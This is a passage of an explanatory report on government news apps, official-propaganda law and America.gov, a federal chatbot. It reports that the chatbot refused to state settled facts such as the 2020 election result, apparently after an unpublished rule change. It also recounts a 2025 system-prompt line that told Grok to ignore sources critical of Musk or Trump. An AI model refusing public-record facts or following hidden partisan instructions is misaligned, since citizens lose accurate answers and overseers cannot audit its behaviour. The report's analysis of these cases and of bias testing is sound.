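A reporter for The Washington Post looked through the app in the week after its launch. That Thursday, Trump fired his attorney general, Pam Bondi. The news made banner headlines at CNN and the New York Times, but by the afternoon the app did not appear to have mentioned it. The "Affordability" section showed that eggs, milk and butter cost less than a year earlier, but left out gas, whose price had risen sharply because of the war with Iran. After Trump spoke about the war on television, the app's top story described a "Powerful Primetime Address". A "wire" section linked to outside news, mostly from right-leaning outlets such as Newsmax and Fox News.

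This was one reporter's review of a single week, and a statement about Bondi could have appeared later. The missing gas price is better evidence of slant, because the section was supposed to cover the cost of living and most drivers know the price of gas.

CJR's *The White House Is Its Own Media Outlet* (2025) includes a larger count, covering three months of links on White House Wire, a page on the administration's website that collects links. The most common source was the White House's own YouTube channel, followed by whitehouse.gov. Official stories can also reach people who never visit a government site. When CJR's reporters asked Google whether Washington was safe, the first item under "news" came from the Defense Department. It read like a news story and quoted an Air Force sergeant, but did not mention that crime in the city had fallen over the previous two years.

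Users of the app at least know whose news they are reading. But Android Authority's *White House releases new app* points out that they see the president's posts without the replies and corrections that surround them on social media. They have to tap through to the original site to find those.

### Who chooses the items?

Staff probably choose the stories in the White House app, and on the present evidence it would be wrong to call it an AI news feed. The app takes its content from WordPress, the ordinary publishing software behind whitehouse.gov. Atomic Computer, a security firm, analyzed the iPhone version and described no system for ranking stories. However, the firm was looking for security flaws, and ranking software on a remote server might not have left any trace in the app.

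Trump TV is harder to judge, because Scribner could not establish who makes its programming decisions. The White House says on its *TRUMP TV* page that the highlights are "updated in real time". But on its first full day, the channel replayed an old speech from the National Prayer Breakfast while the president was addressing the United Nations. That looks more like a fixed playlist than the work of sophisticated software or an attentive editor.

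The app's notification software, from a company called OneSignal, could support a more personal service. It can identify users, record which alerts they open and measure how long they spend in the app afterward. These are standard features that many shops use. Atomic Computer showed that the app includes them but did not show that the White House sends different alerts to different people.

### The argument over a direct line

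The administration argues that an elected president should be able to reach the public without going through journalists, who also choose what to report and what to leave out. The White House promised "a direct line" that would cut "through the noise". A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that Americans had never had "a more direct and authentic relationship with a president".

A government news feed has plenty of precedent. Franklin Roosevelt gave radio talks, Bill Clinton launched the White House website and Barack Obama added a page for petitions. A live stream also has an advantage over a news report, because viewers can watch a whole speech and judge whether a reporter's summary is fair.

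The promise of "no filter, no spin" on the app's official page is much harder to defend. The app avoids outside filtering, but the government still filters what appears there. One headline in its first week was "President Trump Ended Democrats' 'Transgender for Everybody' Insanity", which is spin in the ordinary sense of the word.

Shannon McGregor, who studies political communication at the University of North Carolina, told The Washington Post that the app could be "a propaganda or persuasion tool", and that such material works best on people already inclined to believe the administration. If she is right, the app may change few minds, but it could make supporters less likely to hear about the administration's failures. The historian Jennifer Mercieca asked whether the app belongs to the public and will pass to the next president, as the White House website does, but the White House did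 not answer that question.

The omissions also matter more when people can't easily get news elsewhere, because an official channel can usefully supplement independent reporting but is a poor replacement for it. Trump TV started on the day the main television networks stopped their shared coverage of the White House in protest. CNN, Politico and MS NOW had sued over restrictions on their access, according to The New Indian Express' *White House launches ‘Trump TV’, 24/7 streaming platform* (2026).

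### Federal employees' phones

Members of the public choose to install the app, but in May 2026 the White House began putting it on government employees' work phones. Nextgov's *The White House is ordering agencies to place its new app* reports that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, asked agencies how to install it on every government phone in the executive branch. The Federal Aviation Administration told staff that it would add the app automatically, "as mandated by the White House". By June the Department of Homeland Security reportedly planned to do the same (Moon, 2026, *The White House app will reportedly be auto-installed*).

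David Nesting, a former federal technology official, objected that the app was the same one the public gets and "isn't really operational", though any employer may need to send its staff urgent news. The app also put campaign-style material on staff's work phones, although agencies normally discourage them from looking at such material during working hours. Sonny Hashmi, another former official, was more worried that a flaw in the app could open a way into government networks. Security researchers had already found that it shared users' internet addresses with outside companies. By then, the White House had removed a location-tracking function that had also caused concern.

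Employees can choose not to open the app, but party members and officials in China have had less choice about using Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose name roughly means "study to make the country strong". The Communist Party's propaganda department launched it in January 2019, and the technology company Alibaba helped build it. Users earn points for reading articles, watching videos and passing quizzes, many of them about Xi Jinping, and some workplaces have checked their employees' scores. Each user has an individual score, but it is unclear how far software also chooses different articles for different users.

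India's NaMo app, named after Prime Minister Narendra Modi, provides clearer evidence of personalized content. His party, the Bharatiya Janata Party, runs the app, so it is not strictly an official feed, although users could easily mistake it for one. In 2018 a security researcher found that the app was sending users' data to an American analytics company. The party replied that the analysis helped it match content to each user's language and interests, so that someone who looked up farming would see more about it.

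### What American law allows

The First Amendment stops the government from censoring other people, but it places few limits on what the government can say. Courts call this the government speech doctrine. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city displayed a donated Ten Commandments monument in a park and refused one from a small religious group called Summum. The Supreme Court held that permanent monuments in the park were the city's own speech, so it could choose among them. By the same reasoning, the White House can link to Fox News and leave out CNN. People who dislike the government's message can mainly respond by voting the government out, but that remedy is weaker if the message affects what voters know.

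The doctrine does not let the government present its own message as someone else's. A president can blame his opponents in his own app, but he cannot make civil servants do so under their own names. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Education Department changed its employees' automatic email replies to blame Democrats. A federal court ruled against the department that November, as Democracy Forward (2025) recounts in a complaint about the shutdown messages.

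Separately, Congress's funding laws bar agencies from using the money for "publicity or propaganda purposes". The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has interpreted this as a ban on self-aggrandizing, purely partisan and covert messages, according to PEER, a group that represents public employees. Even the tiny expense of a retweet counts, according to Protect Democracy (2026), a legal advocacy group, which cites a 2017 GAO decision.

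GAO applied the ban to social media in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked supporters of its clean water policy to let a service called Thunderclap post an identical message from all their accounts at once. About 980 people agreed. Their friends and followers could not tell that the agency had written the message, so GAO ruled the message covert propaganda. The White House app would pass this test because it has the government's name on it.

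GAO defines a purely partisan message as one "completely devoid of any connection with official functions" (quoted in Common Cause, 2025). This test is very easy to pass, because one useful sentence may be enough to make a partisan message acceptable. During the shutdown, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banner said that the agency's critical work would continue "during the Democrat-led government shutdown". Common Cause complained that this was illegal, but telling people that the agency was still working is connected with its official functions. The housing department's banner blamed "The Radical Left in Congress" and then promised to help Americans in need, according to OPB's *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (2025).

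Leaving things out is even less likely to break the rule. In 2004 GAO found notable omissions in a government flyer and advertisements about a new Medicare drug benefit, but did not consider the material unlawful. It would probably treat the missing gas price the same way. The ban on self-aggrandizement seems to fit an app full of the president's successes better, but GAO gives agencies considerable room to explain and defend their policies, and its opinions do not bind the executive branch.

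The third limit is the Hatch Act, which bars most executive branch employees from activity aimed at the success or failure of a party or candidate while they are on duty or using government property. The act exempts the president and vice president. Lawyers disagreed about whether the shutdown messages violated it but agreed that they raised ethical problems, according to Nextgov's *Does agency messaging blaming Democrats for government shutdown violate the Hatch Act?* (2025). The legal question is difficult partly because blaming a party for a shutdown is not quite the same as asking people to vote against it.

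The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, took almost a year to rule on the partisan posts. In September 2026 it declined to discipline the agencies but warned them against "derogatory" messages (Newhouse, *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts*, 2026). Agencies could reasonably conclude that they can blame the other party again if they avoid derogatory language. A month later, a week before the midterm elections, the watchdog group CREW published a new round of complaints under the act in *The Trump administration's midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026).

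Hatch Act enforcement is weakest for senior White House staff. The Office of Special Counsel takes cases against ordinary employees to a board that can discipline them, but it reports violations by commissioned White House officers to the president with a recommendation, according to FEDweek's *Prior Policy on Hatch Act and Workplace Items Caused Confusion, OSC Says*. If one of these officers filled the app with campaign material praising the president, the president would decide whether to punish that officer.

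### Stricter rules in Germany and Britain

German ministers may not use official resources for party politics. In 2018 Horst Seehofer, then interior minister, told a news agency that the conduct of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right opposition party, was dangerous for the state. His ministry put the interview on its website. The AfD sued, and in June 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Seehofer was free to give the interview but not to publish it on the ministry's website. The constitution gives parties an equal chance to compete, and he had used a government website, unavailable to his rivals, against one of them.

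The court allows a government to explain its policies and answer criticism if it does so objectively. The headline about Democrats' "insanity" would almost certainly fail that test. Leaving out the gas price might pass, because the German rule protects parties from unfair competition and doesn't give readers a right to a complete account. The rule becomes stricter near an election. In 1977 the court held that a government must then stop publishing reports of its achievements at public expense, which would rule out a list of "policy wins".

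It can be hard to tell whether a minister is speaking for the government or for a party. When the court ruled against Angela Merkel in 2022 over remarks she had made as chancellor about an AfD-backed vote in the state of Thuringia, three of the eight judges disagreed. These rulings also come late. The AfD waited nearly two years for the Seehofer decision, which only declared that he had violated its rights.

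Britain relies more on professional rules for civil servants. Official communications must concern the government's responsibilities, explain things objectively and avoid party politics. Civil servants can therefore publicize a minister's policy but should refuse to write an attack on the opposition. Political appointees called special advisers may be partisan, within limits. Local councils face a firmer rule. A 1986 law forbids them to publish material that appears designed to affect support for a political party.

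These rules still allow one-sided argument. Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government spent about £9.3 million on a leaflet arguing for staying, which went to 27 million homes. This was lawful because the government's policy was to stay, and it sent the leaflet before the final 28 days, when the law restricts such publicity.

| Rule | What it restricts | Would it stop a feed from leaving out bad news? | Who enforces it |
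|---|---|---|---|
| US government speech doctrine | Very little of what the government says for itself | No | Courts |
| US ban on propaganda spending | Covert, self-aggrandizing or purely partisan messages | Probably not | GAO, through opinions that do not bind the executive |
| US Hatch Act | Employees' official activity for or against a party or candidate | No | Office of Special Counsel, or the president for senior White House staff |
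| German party neutrality | Use of official resources for or against a party | Usually not, but the limits tighten near elections | Federal Constitutional Court |
| British communication rules | Party-political or slanted official publicity | Possibly, if the result is not objective | Mostly senior civil servants and ministers |

### If every citizen saw a different feed

All these rules depend on somebody being able to see what the government published. The Washington Post's reporter needed only a phone to notice that gas was missing, and the AfD could show judges the page on the ministry's website. Personalized selection would make such checks much harder.

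Suppose a government publishes 20 items a day and software picks five for each user, from 15,504 possible combinations. On a day when fuel prices and pensions both rise, the software might show pensioners the item about pensions, drivers an item about a new road, and only a few economists the fuel figures. Every item is true, and the government can say that it published the bad news. But most people who buy fuel would not have seen it, and the opposition cannot answer messages it doesn't know about.

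Outsiders could set up test accounts with different ages, addresses and interests, then compare what each one received. This would catch crude differences but miss choices based on months of someone's reading, which a new account cannot easily imitate. A label saying that AI wrote the text wouldn't reveal those choices either, because people might have written every item.

Tailoring news to each reader can be useful. A flood warning should go to people near the river, and a farmer in Tamil Nadu may reasonably want farming news in Tamil. These choices depend on facts that users can supply and check themselves, such as a postcode or a language. Tailoring is riskier when software learns from what people open. If it favors whatever keeps them reading, supporters will probably get more praise of the government and less news that might trouble them, even if no official asked for that.

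The government could publish an archive of everything in the feed, but a list of 20 items would not show which five each person received. An auditor would need the delivery records to find out whether the feed treated voters differently by party, and matching those records to people's politics would create a new privacy risk.

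## Must an official chatbot be politically neutral?

The White House app openly promotes the president. America.gov, which the White House launched six months later, describes itself as politically neutral, according to Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026). On its first day, the site's chatbot contradicted the president on several subjects and then began refusing to discuss some of them.

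### The launch

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of federal purchasing, operates it. Scribner reports that Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said it runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

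The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources. People can type a question, speak it in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means. Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The chatbot declined to give investment advice, then listed some common methods. These included Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, so even a neutral answer can include the president's name if a program is named after him.

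On launch day Trump also signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*. According to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), the order, number 14432, covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except IRS tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. People can ask questions without an account, but the order requires them to sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, to use the site's other services. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has 90 days, until late December, to issue instructions.

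A month after the launch, former government technology leaders proposed going further by changing the underlying systems that decide who is eligible for federal and state benefits and enroll people in them (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*). Either plan would make the site harder to avoid, so its politics would matter more.

### Answers that contradicted the president

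The Associated Press asked the new chatbot about subjects on which Trump has made well-known claims. ABC News carried its report as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), give more examples.

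| Subject | The chatbot's answer | Trump's claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election | Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Fraud stole the victory from Trump | Lotz |
| A third term | The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice | There are "methods" of getting one, though he has also acknowledged the ban | ABC News |
| Barack Obama's birthplace | Hawaii | For years he promoted the theory that Obama was born abroad | Lotz |
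| Climate change | Human emissions have caused most recent warming | It is a "hoax" | ABC News |
| Inflation under Biden | It was not the highest on record | It was the worst ever | The Straits Times |
| Presidential pay | Washington, Hoover and Kennedy gave up theirs before Trump did | He was the first to do so | ABC News |
| The Pentagon | It is the headquarters of the Department of Defense | It houses the Department of War | ABC News |

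An answer can contradict the president and still be wrong. George Washington offered to serve without pay, but Congress gave him a salary and he accepted it. Trump's claim is still false because of Hoover and Kennedy. The Pentagon answer is debatable because Trump signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the department and his America.gov order uses the new name, so official documents now use different names for it.

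The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot's first-day answers were generally based on evidence from government records. Democratic politicians were delighted. Senator Adam Schiff shared a screenshot of the answer about Biden and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

### Refusals, then answers again

While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the Associated Press noticed that the chatbot's answer about the 2020 election had changed. It now replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached and whether a court had convicted him of felonies, both of which are matters of public record.

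At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won the 2020 election. The chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It gave her similar replies about Obama's birthplace and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Jacksonville, Florida, asked who won and then what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses.

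By the time Lotz published her story that afternoon, the chatbot was again telling her that Biden had won, that Obama was born in Hawaii and that people had broken into the Capitol. The chatbot also refused to answer AFP about the election on 30 September, but that day it still corrected Trump's claim about inflation.

### What could explain the changes?

Fortune published Weissert's Associated Press story as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) and also claimed in the headline that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering. The article does not establish this. At least four things could have caused the chatbot to stop, and more than one may have contributed.

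Someone may have edited the chatbot's instructions. A single line in a system prompt can change a model's politics, and Grok's prompt has been edited this way before. In February 2025, users found that it included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk's company xAI blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and removed the line. On America.gov, the timing points to an edit, since the refusals began within hours, while reporters and Democrats were sharing embarrassing answers. Someone could then have loosened the rule on Wednesday, after reporters wrote about the refusals. But having a motive doesn't prove that anyone made an edit, and a simple edit should have affected everyone who asked.

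David Nesting, the former federal technology official who criticized the White House app, suggested a more innocent explanation. A question about the 2020 election may fall on the edge of what the model treats as too political. Because an LLM's word choice is partly random, the same question can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. The site launched with a promise not to offer "campaign or party information", so the chatbot probably had some rule about politics from the start, and a vague rule would leave many questions near the edge.

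Chance alone does not explain long runs of the same response very well. If the chatbot refused the election question at random half the time, the probability that the first ten people all got answers and the next ten all got refusals would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. We can't do this calculation for the real case because reporters did not publish how many times they asked. But they got refusals on several subjects in a row, which would be unlikely if refusals were rare and independent.

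The use of two models could explain why people got different responses at the same time. Gemini may have handled some questions and Grok others, and the two might apply the same rule differently. This fits the mixed responses across New Jersey, Florida and Arkansas on Wednesday. It doesn't explain the change on Tuesday, unless the system began sending more questions to the stricter model.

According to America.gov, the site may cache some answers for up to two hours, saving a copy and showing it to other people who ask the same question. One chance refusal could therefore reach everyone who asked that question during that time, which makes runs of refusals less suspicious. Caching could also keep an old answer in use after an edit. But no copy from Tuesday should have lasted until Wednesday morning, so if people were getting both answers and refusals by then, the system must have been producing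 both.

The most likely explanation seems to be an edit on Tuesday followed by inconsistent enforcement on Wednesday, but the evidence is thin. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the changes might be due to chance, but that guardrails could also be aligning the output with "what the president or his party wants".

The operator could settle much of this from its own records. Dated versions of the system prompt and guardrails would show whether anyone changed them during the launch event. Logs would show which model handled each question and whether the reply came from the cache. GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The chatbot told Axios that it could not share its instructions. Any description it gave would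 have been poor evidence, because a model can describe its own instructions wrongly.

### The federal rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

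Critics can fairly object that the order's definition of neutrality is not itself neutral, because it singles out one dogma, which the president opposes. One of the order's examples of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini, which now helps run America.gov, did this in 2024. The truth-seeking principle, however, favors neither party. A model that told people Trump had won the 2020 election would violate it.

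In December 2025 OMB turned the principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, a supplier has to provide its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model and its limitations, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for more, including how the supplier trained the model, how the model scored on bias tests, and whether another company has modified it. Under the executive order, a supplier that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

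These rules bind the operator of a public chatbot only indirectly. Suppose Google supplies an even-handed model and GSA adds an instruction never to discuss the 2020 election. Google would still have complied with its contract. The order's ban on built-in partisan judgments applies to developers, and it is doubtful whether an agency that writes a system prompt counts as one. The instruction would defeat the purpose of the order, but the order gives citizens no right to sue, and the officials who could object work for the president.

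It is also unclear whether a refusal violates the truth-seeking principle. A chatbot that declines to name the winner has not lied, but it has hardly put historical accuracy first. The exception for judgments that users can see is more helpful. Under it, a political restriction is less objectionable if the site displays it, but America.gov does not display its instructions.

The America.gov order comes closer to binding the operator because it covers the site itself. According to Bureaucracy Times, section 2(e) promises that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. It is hard to reconcile three different responses in two days with the promise of reliability, and a hidden rule against stating an election result would conflict with the promise of transparency. But a promise in an executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to his own officials.

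### Four ways to answer a contested question

"Neutral" can describe several policies. A government could tell its chatbot to report official records, present the main positions, refuse to discuss politics, or state the government's own view. The table applies each policy to two questions. The first, who won the 2020 election, has a settled factual answer. The second, whether the United States should admit more refugees, depends largely on values, though facts bear on it. The replies in the table are invented, but the refugee limit is real. Trump set it when the America.gov order appeared in print.

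| Policy | Who won the 2020 election? | Should the United States admit more refugees? |
|---|---|---|
| Report official records | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 | The limit for fiscal year 2027 is 17,500 |
| Present the main positions | Biden won the official count, but Trump says he was the real winner | Some people stress the duty to help those in danger, others the cost and the risk to security |
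| Refuse politics | No answer | No answer |
| State the government's view | Trump, if the chatbot repeats the president | No, 17,500 is the right limit |

Reporting official records works best for the election. It also gives a useful partial answer about refugees, because many people who ask whether a policy is right don't know what the policy is. A chatbot can still mislead people by reporting records selectively. According to Bureaucracy Times, the 17,500 places are to go primarily to Afrikaners from South Africa. An answer that gave only the number would be accurate but would omit much of the controversy.

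The larger weakness is that the government in power writes the records, so a chatbot that follows them will contradict a president only until his officials rewrite them. The White House website's menu, as shown in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), lists pages called "January 6: A Date Which Will Live in Infamy" and "Election Integrity". Both are official sources, just as the National Archives' count of electoral votes is. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had removed fossil fuels from its web page on the causes of climate change. Nine months later, America.gov still attributed recent warming mainly to human emissions, presumably because other federal pages did.

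Presenting the main positions is better suited to the refugee question, which an official record cannot settle. It works badly for the election, because if the chatbot gives Trump's claim the same weight as the count, readers may conclude that nobody knows who won. It can report that he disputes the result, as long as it makes clear that audits and recounts did not support him. Someone also has to decide which positions count as "main". Iceland gave a similar task to a university, so that ministers would not make that decision.

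Refusing to discuss politics is the easiest policy to defend for a service that mostly helps people renew passports. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails also screen for political rhetoric. People don't need an official chatbot's opinion on refugees, and they can find the arguments elsewhere. But the policy depends on how "political" is defined. If it covers whatever politicians argue about, which is the natural definition, a president could remove any fact from the service by disputing it. Obama's birthplace became a political question only because people, including Trump, kept promoting a false story about it.

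A chatbot can honestly state the government's view if it labels it as such. Someone who asks why the refugee limit is 17,500 should be able to read the president's reasons. But the same policy produces a false answer about the election, because an elected government has the authority to decide how many refugees to admit, but not who won a past vote.

No single rule works well for both factual questions and questions about values. If evidence can settle a question, the chatbot should give the answer and its source, even if politicians dislike it. If the question depends on values, the chatbot can explain the current policy, say whose policy it is and link to the arguments. It should refuse to tell people whom to vote for. Many real questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, mix the two kinds, and the chatbot would have to report what the evidence supports and where experts disagree.

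### How to measure political bias

The reports about America.gov rely on individual questions. These are enough to prove that the chatbot refused to answer, but a tester needs a fair comparison to prove that it was biased.

One way to test neutrality is to ask paired questions that differ, as far as possible, only in the political side they concern. The Associated Press asked whether Trump had been impeached, and the chatbot refused to answer. The matching question is whether Bill Clinton was impeached. If the chatbot refuses both, it has a broad rule about politics. If it answers only the one about Clinton, a Democrat, it is protecting the president or his party. A tester would need many such pairs because any two questions also differ in other ways; Clinton's impeachment, for example, is much older.

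Refusal rates by topic can reveal a slant that the overall rate hides. Suppose a tester asks the chatbot 400 factual questions and it refuses 72, or 18%. The refusals include 60 of the 100 questions about facts that embarrass Republicans, 10 of the 100 about facts that embarrass Democrats, and 2 of the 200 about routine services. Even if every answer it gave were accurate, the chatbot would be withholding embarrassing facts about Republicans six times as often as about Democrats.

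Asking a chatbot the same question many times reduces the effect of chance on the results. If it refuses six times out of 20, the observed refusal rate is 30%, but by a standard calculation the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. With 200 attempts and the same observed rate, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. A tester who repeats this every week could also tell a real change in policy from ordinary variation.

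Caching makes this slower on America.gov. If the site stores an answer for two hours, 200 identical questions in one afternoon might return only a few independent replies. A tester who waited two hours between questions would get 12 independent replies a day and need about 17 days to collect 200. Rewording the question would probably avoid the cache, but the new wording might affect the result, as it did in Jacksonville. The operator could turn off the cache and finish the same test in minutes.

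In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask a model to argue for the Democratic approach to health care and then for the Republican one. Another model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs and Grok 4 in 96%, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic was comparing its own products with competitors' and used its own model as the main grader, though competitors' models got the two highest scores.

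These results suggest that a government can buy fairly even-handed models. They don't establish that America.gov is even-handed, because it probably runs newer versions and certainly adds its own instructions, which tests of the supplier's model don't cover.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats tended to agree with Republicans about this. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. This is encouraging for questions about values, because it means an operator can make a chatbot seem fairer with a simple instruction.

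Perceived slant is a poor way to judge answers to factual questions. Someone who believes that Trump won the 2020 election will see the correct answer as biased, and a chatbot tuned to offend as few people as possible might avoid giving it. A good test would therefore score accuracy on settled questions and use public judgments of fairness only for the rest.

### May an elected government speak for itself?

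The administration could object that neutrality gives too much power to unelected people. Voters chose the president, while Google's engineers and GSA's staff answer to the public only through him. If the chatbot describes his policies in terms he rejects, they are in effect correcting him. American law lets a government promote its own views, and even Germany's stricter neutrality rule allows ministers to explain and defend their policies.

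This is a good argument for letting the chatbot explain what the government is doing and why, but it does not apply to facts that an election cannot change.

People can ignore a press release or delete the White House app, but anyone who needs Medicare or a passport has to deal with the federal government. If America.gov becomes the usual way to apply, the president's supporters and opponents alike will have to trust it to tell them whether they qualify. Someone who has seen it give an evasive answer to a simple question about an election has some reason to doubt its other answers.

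Government services can't be cleanly separated from politics. A chatbot slanted only on questions such as who won the 2020 presidential election might do little direct harm, since nobody has to ask that to apply for Medicare. But people will also ask America.gov how to register to vote, whether a tariff has raised the cost of a parcel, or whether a new law has cut their benefits, and the accurate answer to any of these could embarrass the government.

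The government also loses very little by keeping its advocacy out of the chatbot. It can argue that 17,500 refugees is the right number through its press office, app and 24-hour video channel.

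## What would make governments answer for their chatbots?

America.gov's operator has published no record of changes to the chatbot's instructions. But federal agencies had received advice on keeping such records four years earlier, when the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted Recommendation 2022-3, on automated legal guidance, in June 2022. The recommendation drew on research that Blank and Osofsky (2023) later published as an article.

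### Recommendation 2022-3

The Conference's 20 paragraphs begin with design. An agency should weigh a tool's benefits against the risk of oversimplifying the law, and keep its other ways of helping people. It should publish its procedures for maintaining and reviewing the tool's content, and have both its own staff and outside researchers evaluate the tool. Where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on someone's circumstances, the agency should warn users and link to the statutes and cases.

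Users should be able to reach a person when they get stuck and report any errors they notice. The agency should then correct the tool promptly, show the date of the last update and keep a public, searchable archive that "identifies and explains the updates". It should also consider whether relying on an answer in good faith protects someone from a penalty, and announce its position prominently.

The Conference wrote this when most official chatbots were scripted, but much of it also applies to generative ones. For example, its archive of updates could easily include changes to a system prompt.

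However, the Conference can only advise, and it set no deadlines. Nobody seems to have published a check of every agency against the 20 paragraphs. The best evidence comes from the IRS, where TIGTA audited the debt-collection chatbot for other reasons. The chatbot offers a way to reach an employee, as the Conference wanted, but the IRS had not measured its accuracy or reviewed users' feedback. The agency also stopped surveying live chat users in September 2022, three months after the recommendation, and had not resumed by December 2025.

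The IRS agreed with all the auditors' recommendations, but some of its promises were weak. When told to set standards for judging the chat service, it promised only to look for "potential performance measures" and then make its own recommendations. Lia Colbert, who heads the division responsible, replied that the program "now serves millions of taxpayers annually", according to CPA Practice Advisor. Because so many people use it, the IRS should measure its accuracy.

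The IRS has also turned down suggestions about another of its chatbots. *Chatbot and Live Chat Technology* (2025) lists proposals from the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel, a group of volunteers who advise the agency. One proposal was to transfer people to an employee when they seemed frustrated or kept repeating a question. The IRS declined because users of this chatbot pick from menus and cannot type, so the chatbot could not detect frustration. Presumably, it could still have counted how often someone returned to the same menu.

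Auditors tend to examine services with problems, so other agencies may have done better. But the recommendation seems to have had little effect at the IRS.

### Testing before launch and auditing afterward

Governments could require a chatbot to pass a test before the public uses it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before launch but sets no pass mark. A government could add one, such as 95% accuracy on every subject and no errors on questions where a wrong answer could cause someone to lose a home or a job. Most of the work would be marking the answers. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work.

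Officials can reach a pass mark by choosing easy questions or by making the chatbot refuse hard ones. A strict mark could also block a useful service. GOV.UK Chat, at 90%, would fail a 95% test, even if people left without it then couldn't get through by telephone. A fairer mark would be based on how well the existing service answers the same questions.

A test before launch also reveals little about how a system will perform over the following year, so others have proposed independent audits. In November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act (City & State, 2025). One bill, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), provides for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that would assess agencies' AI tools before they use them and take complaints from the public. Another would make the office publish a list of the AI systems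 it had assessed. The sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, said agencies had been "left to guess their way through AI" (New York City Council, 2025).

The package was at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its use of such tools, so passing a law is evidently not enough. Auditors often cannot force an agency to change. New York City's technology office rejected all seven recommendations in the city comptroller's audit of MyCity.

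Audits can also be slow. TIGTA worked on its IRS audit from August 2024 to September 2025 and published it in June 2026. A generative chatbot might have changed models twice by then. But audits need not be large. In Iceland, Einarsson and colleagues completed their review in about eight weeks with five reviewers.

### Error logs, archives and transcripts

A public error log would list each confirmed wrong answer, the correct rule, and the dates when staff learned of the mistake and fixed it. The Conference's archive of updates is similar, but it would not show uncorrected errors. Staff would have to investigate reports and remove personal details before publishing them. A service that stores conversations, as GOV.UK Chat does for 12 months, might be able to find other people who got the same wrong answer and send them a correction.

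The main objection to a log is that a careful agency, which searches for mistakes and publishes 200, will get worse headlines than a careless one that never looks. Readers would need an error rate from an outside body to tell the two apart.

An archive of prompts and versions would hold dated copies of the system prompt and guardrails, and the model's name. Software teams routinely save old versions of their work, so this should cost little. American agencies may already have to keep some of this material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists algorithms, models and code "written by or for the agency" as likely federal records. System prompts would seem to qualify, though the guidance does not mention them.

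Agencies could keep a record without publishing it, and they will object to publication on security grounds. People also can't fully explain an old answer from an archive unless the archive includes the documents the chatbot searched, which may change every day.

Citizens most need a saved transcript. The Conference recommended providing a dated one, which would cost little. In the United States, though, a transcript would mostly help citizens contest penalties, because courts almost never hold the government to a wrong answer.

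The agency might not keep its own copy. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reported in August that, according to the National Archives, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An output probably becomes a record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. The examples mostly concern employees who use AI to draft or summarize documents, so it is unclear how the test applies to a chatbot's reply to a taxpayer.

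### Human help, contracts and withdrawal

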